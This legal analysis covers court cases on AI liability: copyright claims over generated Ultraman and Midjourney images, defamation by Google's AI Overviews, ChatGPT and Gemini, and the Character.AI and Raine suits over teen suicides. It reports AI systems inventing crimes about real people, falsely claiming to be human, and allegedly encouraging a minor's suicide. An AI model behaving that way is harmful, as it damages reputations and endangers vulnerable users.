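The Guangzhou case concerned a website that offered AI chat and AI drawing. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that a user could type an instruction containing "Ultraman" and receive a picture of him. The licensee itself had generated the pictures in evidence, and the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024, a month and three days after the licensee filed suit, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. The court held the platform directly liable for infringing the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It ordered the platform to take technical measures to stop users from generating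 infringing pictures, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), including the licensee's expenses.

The platform in Hangzhou generated images and also let users train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt a general image model to a particular character or style. Users train one on example pictures, in this case of Ultraman. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) reports that the court found the platform secondarily liable for contributory infringement of the right to distribute a work online. The licensee had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 30,000, about $4,200. It also lost a claim for unfair competition, according to Hogan Lovells.

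The Hangzhou Intermediate Court upheld the result on 30 December 2024. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court found that the platform should have known about the infringing training and failed to take effective steps against it. The platform had to remove the infringing pictures and models. But the courts refused to make it delete everything related to Ultraman because people may lawfully use the character for study, research or private enjoyment, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*.

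The facts fit the findings of direct liability in Guangzhou and secondary liability in Hangzhou. In the Guangzhou case, the user supplied only a name, and the service supplied everything that made the picture look like Ultraman. In the Hangzhou case, users brought the character to the platform, so the court treated their conduct as the main infringement and considered how carefully the platform had supervised them.

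A platform that takes more care can escape secondary liability. In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered AI copies of Medusa, a character from the Chinese series *Fights Break Sphere*. Chambers reports that the court held the user directly liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaint procedure and copyright rules in its user agreement. There was also no evidence that the platform was at fault. Such precautions would have helped OpenAI much less in Munich, where the court held the company liable for its own copying.

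### Who pressed the button in American law

Strict liability for direct infringement could make the owner of any automatic copying machine liable for whatever its customers copy. To avoid this, many courts require a volitional act, meaning conduct that directly causes the copy.

The rule grew out of *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a federal judge in California held that an internet access company had not directly infringed copyright when its computers automatically stored and passed on a subscriber's post. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an appeals court applied the rule to a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision ran on its own servers. Cablevision's equipment copied a programme when a customer pressed "record", but the court held that the customer had made the copy, much as a copy shop's customer does with a self-service photocopier. The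 federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states adopted a similar causation test in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017).

An AI provider can argue that its system also responds automatically, but Cablevision's customer selected a finished programme, and the recorder contributed nothing to it. In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), a case about streamed television, Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a video-on-demand service also responds automatically but can be the direct infringer because the company has chosen what is in its catalogue. A provider that trains a model on particular films has made a somewhat similar choice, although it has not chosen which character will appear in which answer.

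### From the video recorder to Cox

If the user is the direct infringer, the provider can still be secondarily liable. The Supreme Court limited this liability in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Universal and Disney had sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorders to tape films from television. By five votes to four, the justices held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if it is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. One such use was recording a programme to watch it later, which the Court considered fair use.

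The Sony decision protects the maker of a dual-use device even if the maker knows that some buyers will infringe. However, Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it. Midjourney runs its model on every request and could change what the model returns, so the comparison with Sony is weaker than it looks.

In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability further. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers whom they had repeatedly reported for piracy, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court reversed the finding of contributory liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff must now prove that the company intended the infringement, and can do so only by showing that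 it induced people to infringe or provided a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but would have kept other forms of secondary liability available.

The Hangzhou platform might well have escaped contributory liability under this rule, since the appeal court faulted it for failing to prevent infringement it should have known about. The rule has already changed American AI cases. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI argued that the newspaper could not prove the required intent, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

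### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California, alleging direct and secondary infringement. Their complaint includes the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", quoted by Radel-Cormann (2025) in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* describes another prompt, "Superhero fight scene", which names no character but produced a picture that the studios reproduce as an example of infringement. The studios also complain that Midjourney displays users' pictures of their characters on its public Explore page to attract customers. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September 2025, and the court has combined the two.

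Midjourney answered that it makes new works in response to users' prompts and cannot police tens of millions of users, who include the studios. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney relies instead on copyright owners to notify it.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney answered that the studios rely on guesswork and on other people's conduct, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The Explore page is probably the studios' best evidence of such promotion. They would have difficulty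 showing that the service is tailored to infringement, since people plainly use it to make many lawful pictures.

PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-October. On 29 September the court had also approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. That material could show how many pictures of Chewbacca were used in training.

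Midjourney's motion does not challenge the direct infringement claim. If the motion succeeds, the suit will depend even more on whether the company or the user performed the volitional act, and the two example prompts may lead to different answers. A user who types "Chewbacca" has at least picked the character, as Cablevision's customer picked a programme. But if the user asks for superheroes fighting, without picking a character, it is hard to see who besides Midjourney could have caused a particular one to appear.

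### How far the prompt determined the expression

OpenAI argued in Munich, much as Jason Allen did in Colorado, that the user's prompt determined the output. Allen wanted to claim a copyright, and OpenAI wanted to avoid liability for infringing one. The Munich court and the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the argument for much the same reason, that the system had supplied the expression. The Chinese rulings are also compatible with each other on this point. Li's long list of instructions and settings made him the author in *Li v. Liu*, while the single word "Ultraman" left the Guangzhou platform responsible for the picture.

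The studios could use the same user instructions against Midjourney that the Copyright Office used against Allen, as evidence that the system supplies details the user didn't specify.

Still, a person can cause a copy without contributing any expression to it, as someone who photocopies a novel does. A prompt can therefore make the user an infringer without coming close to making them an author, and typing "Chewbacca" may be such a prompt. Authorship requires the user to have determined new expression, whereas selecting existing expression and having it copied can be enough for infringement.

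The Munich reasoning would help the illustrator who recognises her drawing in the bicycle shop's fox. The owner's prompt neither named her nor supplied her work, so if the picture reproduces her drawing, the provider made that copy. The shop could also be liable, because it put the picture on its own website. If the owner had instead uploaded her drawing and asked the tool to add a lamp, the provider could argue much more convincingly than OpenAI did that the user made the copy.

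## False statements about real people: Google's AI Overviews and the American defamation suits

Unlike the songs ChatGPT reproduced in the GEMA case, a false accusation in AI output may have no earlier author, because a system can attach one firm's misconduct to another firm's name. A German court has held the company behind such a system liable without asking whether anyone there was careless. Under American defamation law, liability depends on whether someone was careless, which is hard to determine when no person composed or read the statement.

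### What the overviews claimed about two publishers

Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a generative model composes from web pages and that Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, somebody searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It claimed that the business trapped customers in subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, and kept changing its name so that it was hard to trace. It also named a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

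A second search six days later produced a different text, with a new accusation about bills for phone calls that never took place. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, which was about another business and mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyer complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still returned similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

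The publishers applied for a preliminary injunction, and the regional court that had decided the GEMA cases granted most of it on 28 May. The judgment, LG München I (2026), bans Google from repeating eight accusations about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. It cited customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service. The court held that posts by unknown people on review sites did not prove the complaints were true, and that none of the complaints described a customer unknowingly taking out a subscription.

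### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law lets a court order anyone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights to stop, even if that person was not at fault. It distinguishes direct interferers, who cause the harm themselves, from indirect interferers, who only contribute to it. Search engines are normally treated as indirect interferers. A 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, requires them to act against someone else's web page only after they learn of an obvious violation. Google argued that its overviews should be treated the same way because they merely displayed other people's information.

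The Munich judges gave three reasons for treating Google as a direct interferer. First, Google's system had reworded and reorganized the material into an opening answer, a list of the scam's supposed features and advice on what to do. Second, and most important to the judges, the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers with the dubious firms in the text. Third, treating Google otherwise would leave a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made these accusations, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some checking to detect.

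The law firm Grünecker questions the first reason in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The firm points out that search engines have always used automated processes to organise and present information, and it doubts that putting the result in ordinary sentences should automatically make it the operator's statement. The objection is fair, since even a faithful summary uses new words, but it does not help Google when a summary makes an accusation that no source contains.

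The judges attributed that accusation to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. The user had typed a company's name and accepted a suggested search term. In the court's view, the overview went beyond the search term because it formulated an answer. This resembles the reasoning in the GEMA case, where the users' questions had not specified any of the words in the lyrics.

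The court was less strict about when Google has to check a statement. It considered requiring a check only after somebody complains, but left the point open because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their owners. Grünecker thinks this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it was. It is also more practical, since Google's staff can review an overview identified in a complaint but can't read every overview in advance.

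By the time of the ruling, the disputed texts no longer appeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still issued the injunction because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the accusations again.

### The argument that users can check

At the hearing, Google argued that people know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links to check it. The judges answered with the press-law rule that a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The judges treated the overviews the same way because each contained a complete statement and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. They added that the overviews would be much less useful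 if everybody had to check every link.

Checking an AI Overview can also be harder than Google suggested. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi for The New York Times. Overviews based on the Gemini 3 model were right 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. A user who followed the links often could not have told a correct answer from an invented one.

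It is less clear what a prominent warning would have achieved. The judges mentioned that the text contained none, which suggests that one could matter. But they also reasoned that a person who makes a false statement is not normally excused just because others could have disproved it.

### An opinion that nobody holds

German law protects opinions more strongly than factual claims, because people do not have to justify what they think. The sentence about dubious business practices mixed facts with a judgment about them, so the court classified it as an opinion. The court therefore had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation.

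The judges gave little weight to Google's side. The opinion in the overview rested on a false factual claim, the supposed connection with other firms, and it reflected no one's conviction because an algorithm had generated it. The judges saw the overviews mainly as part of Google's business, and at most secondarily as the company's contribution to public debate.

Google is thus responsible for the words without getting the full protection a speaker gets. The two rules serve different purposes. The court held Google responsible for the sentence because Google could prevent it. Freedom of expression protects people from having to suppress what they believe, and no one at Google believed anything about Verlagshaus24. A user who read an AI-written review, agreed with it and posted it would have a much stronger claim to that protection.

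The argument leaves out the public, who can benefit from a well-founded criticism whether a person or a machine wrote it. It would be worrying if a court used this argument to ban an overview that accurately summarised real complaints. In this case, the court would probably have reached the same result based on the false connection alone.

### The claims that failed and the appeal

The publishers lost on two points. They objected to the claim in the overview that they worked with a named debt collection agency. Working with such an agency is not disreputable enough to make Google prove the claim, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they did not.

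The publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. But the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a known scam that does exactly this, which is hard to reconcile with the court's finding. The judges may have thought the sentence described the scam rather than the publishers, although it included a warning to be extremely careful with Verlagshaus24.

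Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The order is preliminary and awards no damages, which would normally require fault under German law.

### Other German rulings

Two German courts had considered similar questions in 2025. In Frankfurt, a surgeon sued Google under competition law over an AI Overview. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court accepted in principle that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case on 10 September because this overview was not false. Two weeks later, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, the same kind of right as in Munich, and barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating its chatbot Grok's false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

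Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, groups these rulings with Munich and with a May 2026 decision from Hamm on unfair competition, and sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its system generates. LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after Munich, counts against that. The court refused part of a perfume group an injunction over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. Grünecker reports that the judges thought users would understand the overviews as summaries of other websites, and saw Google as providing only the technical framework.

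The two courts disagree partly because the legal claims were different. The question in trademark law is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and a company can generate a sentence about perfume without advertising it. But the courts also differ on what an ordinary user thinks an overview is, and higher courts will have to settle that. The Hamm judges have allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

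### Section 230 and the provider's own content

An American court would first have to consider Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a defence that Google did not have in Munich. The 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If somebody posts a lie about Daniel Hale on Facebook, Hale can sue the person who posted it, but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knows that the post is false.

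The immunity covers only information that someone else provides. The Act defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

Ordinary search results have remained protected even when they were misleading. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his name and found a Google preview that placed it right after words about indecency with a child. Those words came from a different case in the same collection of court reports. The appeals court held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's text. The Munich overviews also created a false association, but Google's system composed the sentences about Verlagshaus24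 instead of excerpting them from a source.

This is the main reason to think that Section 230 does not protect invented output. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, saying that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have provided. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

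Later that year, Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI companies should not have blanket immunity and that immunity would depend on technical details. A tool that quotes a web page has a better claim to it than one that writes its own summary. Later cases have confirmed their expectation that plaintiffs would also face many other obstacles, including having to prove the defendant's state of mind.

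A provider could still argue that the substance of its output comes from its training data or from the user's prompt. That argument is plausible when a system accurately repeats a lie from a newspaper's website, or when a user asks it to improve a defamatory paragraph. It is weak when the accusation appears in neither the training data nor the prompt.

The appeals court in Philadelphia narrowed the immunity further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok's video recommendations to a ten-year-old girl were the company's own expressive activity, even though other people had made the videos. A court that followed this approach would be unlikely to give more protection to a company whose system also wrote the text. But the two best-known American rulings on AI defamation, *Walters* and *Starbuck*, do not decide whether Section 230 applies.

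### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the firearms website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. The real lawsuit did not involve him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, where Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but before a trial.

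According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Cason gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT carried disclaimers that it could make mistakes, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl also knew from past experience that it made things up. The law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl found the accusation suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Riehl never published the accusation, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he had not believed it.

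This part of the ruling is narrower than it may seem, because Riehl was researching the very lawsuit that the output described and had unusually good reasons to doubt it. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may see the same disclaimer and have no other reason to doubt the answer. A general warning that answers can be wrong does not show that this particular answer is wrong, and companies do not expect people to disbelieve the tools they offer.

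Cason's second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. His lawyer argued that a careful person would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people. The ABA Journal reports that Cason rejected this argument because a publisher is not negligent merely for knowing that it can make a mistake. She relied on OpenAI's efforts to warn users and on its expert, who said the company led its industry in trying to reduce errors.

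Leading the industry is useful but not conclusive evidence of care, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand made that point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but he held the owners responsible for not having them. Walters needed evidence of a specific precaution that OpenAI could reasonably have taken but did not.

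He also failed to meet the stricter test for public figures, who must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Cason wrote that nobody at OpenAI was shown to have "any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes invents things was not enough to prove actual malice.

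The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that the output had not harmed him, and without proof of actual malice the court could not presume harm. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, tried to avoid these problems by complaining to Google before he sued. According to his lawsuit, he posted publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and named the company's chief executive in the post. A Google employee corresponded with him about it but later wrote that she had been unable to help. He posted again in February 2024, the month Google merged Bard into Gemini, and sent the company two letters in the summer of 2025.

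He then sued in Delaware over 22 statements dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after the second letter. They included accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any were true, but asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Meghan Adams refused to do so on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026).

At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations and asks whether it is reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win, so Adams did not find that Google had defamed anybody. Google had agreed, for this motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory. It argued instead that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or actual malice.

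Starbuck's evidence of publication came partly from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not rely on this figure while claiming that the same system produced fabrications. Adams allowed the figure because it might be correct. She also relied on Starbuck's allegation that two people had approached him about accusations they had read.

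Google cited *Walters*, with limited success. Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled on a full record, but Adams had not yet seen evidence of what warnings Google displayed or who saw them. She also noted that Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that the reader believed it. A recipient as sceptical as Riehl would therefore help Google less in Delaware than Riehl helped OpenAI in Georgia.

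The hardest issue was the company's state of mind. Starbuck is a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so actual malice has to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. He cannot combine one employee's knowledge with another's decision and attribute both to Google. He offered two theories of how the people responsible knew the statements were false.

One theory is that Google deliberately built a bias against Starbuck into its AI. The evidence is again the chatbot's own output, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but let it proceed, because the system might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. The chatbot's output is weak evidence, because a language model generates text about its makers' motives in the same way that it generates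 text about Starbuck's criminal record, which he says it invented. Internal documents or testimony could support the theory.

The other theory is much stronger. If the letters identified the false accusations, and the people responsible for Gemini's output received the letters and did nothing, those people arguably knew what Gemini was showing users. Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department and that nobody had shown the court their contents. Adams answered that running an AI system is a team effort, and that the legal department might be among those responsible. Starbuck will eventually have to prove all this by clear and convincing evidence.

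He had also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Why fault is hard to locate

When a newspaper prints a false accusation, a reporter has written it and an editor has usually read it, and their notes and emails can show what they knew. No OpenAI employee had read the sentence about Walters before Riehl did. The engineers knew that ChatGPT would produce some false statements, but not that it would produce this one. Actual malice, as Cason applied it, concerns the particular statement, so knowing the general error rate, however high, is not enough to prove it.

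A company that receives a complaint learns of one falsehood but may not know about the next, because the system composes a new answer each time. For example, a company told of an invented assault conviction does not necessarily know that users will later read about an invented shooting. A jury could still find it reckless to ignore a long series of similar accusations against the same person.

The company also needs a way to stop the false statements it knows about. In 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Blocking a name prevents the false statement but also suppresses everything true about that person and anyone else with the same name. Comparing an answer with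 its sources, as the Munich court expects of Google, is more precise, but it works only if the system drew on identifiable sources.

Negligence is easier to apply than actual malice, because a court can examine how the company tested its system and handled complaints without having to find anyone who knew about the sentence. Daniel Hale, the mechanic in the bicycle shop's advertisement, is a private person and would usually need to prove only negligence. Against the provider, he would need to identify a reasonable safeguard that it had left out, and he could not rely on a complaint he made after the advertisement appeared. In Germany, he could seek an injunction against the provider without proving fault. He would still have to persuade the court that text returned to a single user was the provider's own statement, as an overview on Google's search page was.

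His case against the shop is still the easier one, and the provider's warning would strengthen it by showing that the shop owner had been told to check. The same warning might persuade an American court that the provider had been careful. AEI likewise concludes from *Walters* that journalists would be careless to publish a chatbot's output without verifying it.

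## A chatbot blamed for a death: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he could not name a precaution the company had failed to take. Families who blame a chatbot for a death usually name several, because they sue over the product's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early test of that approach, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide.

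### The app and the people sued

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with characters that a language model plays, including celebrities, fictional figures and characters that users create. Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died in February 2024.

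His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the app had made her son dependent on it, that characters had held sexual conversations with him, and that one had encouraged his death. His last messages with that character were affectionate and did not mention suicide, so it would have been hard to build a case on them alone.

Garcia sued the developer Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. Google objected that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but in her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the case against Google continue on two theories.

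The first was that Google had made a component of the product. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google supplied computing power the app could not have existed without. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, because its researchers had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's text. As in Starbuck's suit against Google, the judge was ruling on unproven allegations.

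### Why the app could count as a product

Florida applies strict liability for defects only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and one federal appeals court had rejected such a claim over the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Conway found a way around this in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man claimed that a ride-hailing app had distracted the driver who hit him. The Florida judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a fault in the app, not an idea it expressed. Conway divided Garcia's complaint the same way. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. The design choices were the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and the programming that gave characters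 human mannerisms. Characters would stutter, appear to be typing and, when asked, often insist that they were real people.

Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

She also let the negligence claim proceed. Garcia could not show that the company had custody of her son, which is the usual basis in Florida for a duty to prevent a suicide. But Conway thought the defendants had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk they could control. The only claim she dismissed outright was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia.

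### Why a design claim needs no author

If Garcia had sued only over what the character wrote, the court would have had to decide whose words they were. The company trained the model, a user may have written the character's description, and Sewell's own messages shaped the replies. The court might also have had to consider what the speaker meant, even though no person wrote the sentences.

A jury can decide a design claim without answering those questions. It can ask whether a company should have offered the app to children without checking their ages, and whether a check would have prevented the death. Neither answer depends on who wrote the character's lines, or whether they had an author. The second question can still be difficult, because a missing age check does harm only through the conversations that follow.

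In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thinks the distinction fails for that reason. He argues that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app communicates, and that designing an app is itself a form of expression. His argument is persuasive about the human mannerisms, since a character can stutter or claim to be human only in words, but less so about a reporting button, which would work the same way whatever the characters wrote.

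Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the Constitution prevents the government from requiring one online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025) by upholding a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. That ruling concerned sexual material, so it helps Garcia's complaint about sexual conversations more than it would help a general demand that chatbots check every user's age.

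### Why the judge would not yet call the output speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies compared the case to earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that the difference in medium didn't matter.

The company relied on its users' right to receive the output. Conway allowed it to assert that right for them, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway thought it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". It had compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas through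 characters, dialogue and plot, but it had not explained which similarities mattered.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett asked whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful makes its own expressive choice, as it does when it programs a rule to remove a particular opinion. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's decisions. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could still argue the point again with evidence.

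Goldman calls this plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks the real question is who was speaking, and that the defendants avoided it by relying on their users' rights. That strategy had an advantage for them, because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech may find it harder to deny that it published them in a defamation case.

Parts of the ruling are also hard to reconcile. If users have a right to receive ideas, it should not matter much whether a person chose each sentence, since a reader can learn from a machine's explanation of tax law or enjoy its story. But even if Conway had called the output speech, the company would not automatically have won, because people can still sue over some kinds of speech, such as defamation.

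The question is still open. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants take it to an appeals court early, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

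### The settlement

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before a jury could hear her case, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, CNN, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

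The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. Conway's order therefore remains a trial judge's preliminary ruling on untested allegations. It shows how a family can get past a motion to dismiss, but not whether Garcia could have proved that a different design would have saved her son.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that it encouraged him to end his life. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

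One of their design allegations identifies a specific precaution. They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it had no practical way to intervene.

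OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used the system, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In its filing, quoted by TechSpot, the company also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI's terms prohibited users from seeking advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on output.

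The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The misuse defence depends heavily on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the use. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two tests for defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the design caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

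OpenAI's ban on asking for advice about self-harm suggests that the company foresaw such requests. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with the chatbot each week. That disclosure came after Adam's death, so the Raines would still need to show what the company knew before he died. The contract may not help OpenAI much, because minors can often cancel their agreements. Garcia had disclaimed any contract her son made with Character Technologies.

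OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. A jury could conclude that Adam would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. The 100 referrals to help could support either side. They show that OpenAI had built in a safeguard, but also that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation.

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 California suits against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), although the National Law Review counts 12. Coordination lets one court manage the evidence and shared legal questions but does not decide who is right. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in October, which they expect to join the proceeding.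 No ruling on the misuse defence had emerged by then.

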